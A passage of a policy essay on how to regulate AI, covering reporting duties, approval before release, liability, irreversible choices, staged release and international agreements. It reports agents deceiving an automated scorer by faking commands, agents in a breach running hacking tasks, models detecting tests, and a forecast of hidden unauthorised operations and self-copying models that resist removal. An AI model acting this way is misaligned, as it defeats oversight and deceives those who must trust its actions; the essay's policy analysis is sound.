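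Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Process rules might require developers to register models, assess risks or report incidents. Not knowing enough about a risk can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt a reporting duty sooner. Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would produce evidence without assuming that any particular risk is real. One would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined had that measure in February 2025.

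One objection is that these duties would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that leading companies have already promised to carry out the most expensive ones. Another objection is that the duties would lead to stricter regulation. If so, Casper and colleagues say, it would be because the information persuaded legislators, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. They also respond to McGregor's concern that a frank record of a danger can be used against the company in court. Companies are safer writing nothing down under a voluntary system, but if the law requires the record, a company that leaves it out is breaking the law.

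The two sides come closest to agreeing on process rules. Narayanan and Kapoor also support policies that gather evidence, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that governments set up reporting by frontier developers. California has also moved toward such rules. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, saying that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science", and a year later he signed SB 53, a less strict bill that mostly requires disclosure. But information protects people only if someone acts on it. OpenAI had several days' warning before the attack on Hugging Face, and the Federal Aviation Administration had years of data on close calls near Washington.

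The case for waiting also depends on later incidents being at least as easy to understand as earlier ones. Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach, doubted this in August 2026. In about 7% of the transcripts she and her colleagues studied, an agent had pretended to run one command while running another. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and the investigators could still detect this. Agents that set out to deceive people might hide far more, and companies might conceal what they found. Cotra thought that within six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden, unauthorised operation running inside an AI company.

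This is one investigator's forecast, and detection methods may also improve. But if she is right, a government that waits for clearer evidence may face incidents that are each more serious and harder to investigate than the last.

### What approval before release would require

Approval is the strictest common form of ex ante regulation, and the United States adopted it for drugs after thalidomide. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024, preliminary draft) defines it as a combination of compulsory experiments and a veto. The firm must test its product before selling it, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow the sale.

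The tests that firms run to win approval matter as much as the regulator's power to refuse it. The regulator demands more evidence than a firm would need to satisfy itself, so the firm runs more tests than it otherwise would. Approval is therefore another way of learning, in which trial participants are exposed to the risk before the general public. A company that will need approval for future products also has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator.

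Carpenter doubts that the drug system would transfer easily to AI. A drug is one molecule, so a thousand patients who take it provide a thousand comparable cases. But people can modify an AI model cheaply, and it is unclear when the result counts as a new product. If every modified version needed approval, regulators might be overwhelmed and miss the dangerous ones. Drug regulators also know which companies are developing drugs and can follow their trials, whereas somebody might train or adapt an AI model without regulators knowing. Doctors have spent a century learning what drugs can do to the body, and they know how to check for harms such as liver damage, but nobody has a comparable list of harms to check for in AI.

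Regulators could instead test AI models as they test banks, by simulating a crisis and seeing what fails. Such tests do not require thousands of identical cases. But Carpenter knows of no financial regulator that requires a firm to pass one before it releases a product. Identifying the companies may be easier than he fears if training the most capable models remains too expensive for all but a few firms.

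Carpenter neither endorses nor rejects approval regulation for AI. He suggests that governments could try parts of it, since AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, and officials would learn from each attempt.

### When lawsuits are enough

Opponents of approval often propose liability instead. The economist Steven Shavell set out when this works better than safety rules. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which a law journal published in 1984, gives four considerations:

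1. **Knowledge.** Liability has an advantage if firms understand the risks better than officials do.
2. **Ability to pay.** Regulation has an advantage if a firm could cause more harm than it can pay for.
3. **The chance of escaping a lawsuit.** Regulation has an advantage if victims often cannot sue successfully.
4. **Administrative costs.** Liability is usually cheaper, because courts get involved only after harm occurs, whereas inspectors must also check products that never hurt anyone.

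AI developers know more than officials about their training data and internal tests, which favours liability. However, as Bengio and colleagues point out, even developers cannot reliably predict how a model will behave, so they cannot respond fully to the legal risk it creates.

The second consideration strongly favours regulation for the worst harms. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $500 million. It would therefore be better off not spending $1 billion on a precaution that removed the risk, even though the precaution would prevent $50 billion in expected damage.

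Insurance could correct part of this if the insurer charged careless companies more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that the law would have to require insurance, because a company has no reason to insure against losses it would never have to pay. Insurers would also have few past AI disasters on which to base their prices.

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) gives a formula for setting damages when firms can escape lawsuits. If a firm pays for only a fraction q of the harms it causes, damages must equal the harm divided by q to give it the right incentive. If only one in 50 victims of a biased hiring system wins in court, that victim would have to receive 50 times the actual loss. Harms that are hard for regulators to trace are usually also hard for victims to prove.

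*Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes an approval process for frontier AI, raises a problem with negligence, the most common basis for liability. Victims must show that a developer was careless, but there is little agreement about what a careful developer would have done. A firm that follows the industry's usual practice will probably not lose in court, so it has little reason to invent better safeguards.

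Lawsuits are also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the legal process costs at least a dollar for every dollar that victims receive. But for the many AI products that harm few people, lawsuits probably cost less than inspecting every product.

Together, the four considerations favour liability for harms such as a deleted database, where the victim knows what happened and the company can pay, and regulation for catastrophes and harms that victims cannot detect. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly finds liability reasonably suited to harms from products such as consumer robots, but weak as a way to govern the development of frontier models.

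*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024) argues for relying on liability more broadly. It criticises a draft of the EU's AI Act for requiring training data to be "free of errors and complete", which is impossible for a large dataset, and for relying on human overseers, who would be too slow and miss rare errors. The final act requires error-free and complete data only "to the best extent possible". The criticism is a good reason to be wary of detailed technical rules, but relying on liability does not solve the problem of a company that cannot pay.

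Governments can regulate before harm occurs and also hold firms liable afterward. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) examines a situation in which regulators know too little about each firm and firms sometimes escape paying for the harm they cause. It finds that the best policy is then generally to set a minimum standard for everyone and use liability to encourage firms to do more where they can do so cheaply.

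### When a choice cannot be undone

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a choice between preserving a natural area and developing it, for example by building a dam. Development is permanent, but people may later learn that the area was worth more than they thought. Preserving it keeps both options open. Arrow and Fisher showed that a planner should therefore count the lost option as an extra cost of development, even if the planner is not averse to risk.

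The argument assumes that people will get the new information whether or not anyone builds the dam. If they can get it only by building, then waiting preserves the option but doesn't provide the information.

Two economic models of AI differ on how soon society should adopt it. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), assume that a new technology speeds up growth but may cause a disaster, after which some industries cannot switch back to the old technology. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the new technology is safe, even if few of them use it. In this model, society should adopt it slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster growth is a reason for slower adoption. Companies that do not bear all the damage will adopt it too quickly. In Gans's model,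 people learn by using AI, which is a reason to adopt it sooner, especially if they can withdraw it.

A small example shows how much depends on these assumptions. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that it is harmful, in which case it also causes a harm of 60 per period. Using it for one period reveals for certain whether it is harmful.

If society adopts the technology now, the expected value of the first period is 10 − 0.1 × 60, or 4. If stopping ends the harm, society keeps the technology in the second period only if it is safe, which is worth 0.9 × 10, or 9, for a total of 13. If society instead waits one period, and free laboratory tests reveal whether the technology is safe, it gets nothing in the first period and 9 in the second.

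Now suppose that once the harm begins, it continues even if society stops using the technology. Adopting now is worth 4 in each period, or 8 in total, so waiting for the tests is better. But if society can discover the harm only by using the technology, waiting is worth just 4, because society learns nothing before the second period.

| | Adopt now | Wait one period |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stopping ends the harm; tests can reveal it | 13 | 9 |
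| Stopping ends the harm; only use reveals it | 13 | 4 |
| The harm persists; tests can reveal it | 8 | 9 |
| The harm persists; only use reveals it | 8 | 4 |

Waiting is better in only one of the four cases, by a small margin that grows with time. Over ten periods, immediately adopting a technology whose harm persists is worth 40, while waiting one period for the test results is worth 81. If stopping ends the harm, adopting immediately is worth 85, still slightly better than waiting.

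The best choice in the last row, where the risk is irreversible and tests are uninformative, depends on the size of the harm. If the harm were 110 per period instead of 60, adoption would lose 1 per period on average, and the best choice would be never to adopt. Adoption would also lose on average in Bostrom's cases, unless their probability is extremely small.

A small trial may be better than immediate full adoption. Suppose that society first uses the technology at 5% of full scale, with benefits and harms reduced in proportion, and expands in the second period unless the trial reveals harm. Even if the harm persists, the plan is worth 4.2 + 4.75q, where q is the probability that the trial detects a real harm. With perfect detection, the plan is worth 8.95, compared with 8 for full adoption. If the trial detects the harm only 5% of the time, the plan is worth about 4.4. The trial is better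 than full adoption only if q is above 80%.

### Combining early and late rules

Staged release applies this idea to AI. A developer might test a model in isolation, then release it to a few hundred users, then to everyone, meeting a set standard of evidence before each expansion. Monitoring matters as much as the size of the first group. Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police came from a small exercise, but nobody read the record for 72 days. The strictest standard should apply before a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer cannot return to an earlier stage afterwards.

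Another approach is to decide in advance what a developer must do if it finds a particular danger. If tests showed that a model could help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen, for instance, the developer would have to strengthen its safeguards before releasing the model. People who disagree about how likely this is can still agree on the response. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and these frameworks often contain such commitments. Most are voluntary, and companies usually run the tests themselves. A commitment also has no effect if the test misses the danger, which is more likely when a model can detect that it is being tested.

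Some laws apply only when training a model uses more than a set amount of computing power. This amount is easy to measure but only roughly related to danger, and the link has weakened now that developers can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds for process rules, where a mistake means a company does some unnecessary paperwork, which is much less harmful than a mistaken ban.

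Governments could also require approval only where the risks are gravest. The United States requires the fullest review only for the riskiest medical devices, such as many implants. Lawfare points out that aviation combines approval of new aircraft with rules on who may fly them and how airlines must maintain them. An AI law could similarly require approval for the few most capable models, require a larger group to report serious incidents, and make everyone liable for harm they cause.

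A rule requiring approval only before sale would have missed most of the agents in the Hugging Face breach, because they ran on a prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. Drug companies need permission to test a drug on people as well as to sell it. The equivalent for AI would be requiring permission to run dangerous tests, such as giving thousands of agents hacking tasks with their safeguards switched off.

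All these designs need officials who can judge the evidence. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should build this capacity now, while they are still uncertain what AI will do, so that they can act quickly later. This would be useful to both sides of the dispute, though a government that is able to restrict AI may be more tempted to do so.

### National experiments and harms that cross borders

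If one country requires chatbots to limit the length of conversations and another does not, both can learn by comparing the results. A single international rule would prevent that comparison. Bengio and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of international coordination, along with long negotiations and less freedom for countries to suit rules to their own circumstances. When a harm stays mostly within one country and that country can correct it, these drawbacks are a good reason to leave regulation to national governments.

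National trial and error works less well when the harm crosses borders. Suppose that developers in each of ten countries create an independent 1% yearly risk of a disaster that would affect everyone. The total risk is about 9.6% a year. A country that eliminates its own share reduces the risk to its citizens only to 8.6%, while bearing the full cost of its precautions. Bostrom therefore called the reduction of existential risk a global public good, which countries will tend to undersupply if each acts alone.

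The Annex 13 rules on aviation crash investigations show that countries can at least share what they learn. A similar agreement for AI could give investigators in a victim's country access to a foreign developer's records. Governments could sign it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Less formal channels would also help. R Street Institute (2023) emphasises the role of professional bodies and nongovernmental groups in drawing attention to AI risks and coordinating responses across borders.

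But a country can protect itself from an unsafe aircraft more easily than from some of the harms AI could cause. After the second 737 MAX crash, most other countries banned the aircraft from their airspace before the United States did. A country cannot keep out a pathogen by closing its airspace, and it would struggle to keep out a computer worm. For such harms, an agreement to share lessons would come into use only after the damage had spread, so countries that want protection would also have to agree on limits beforehand.

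Those limits could depend on evidence. Governments might agree now that if tests showed a model could copy itself to other computers and resist removal, all of them would stop training more capable models until they had agreed on safeguards. They could make this agreement even if they disagreed about how likely such a model is. But they would have to trust one another's tests, and a country that was ahead in AI would have a strong incentive not to report such a result.
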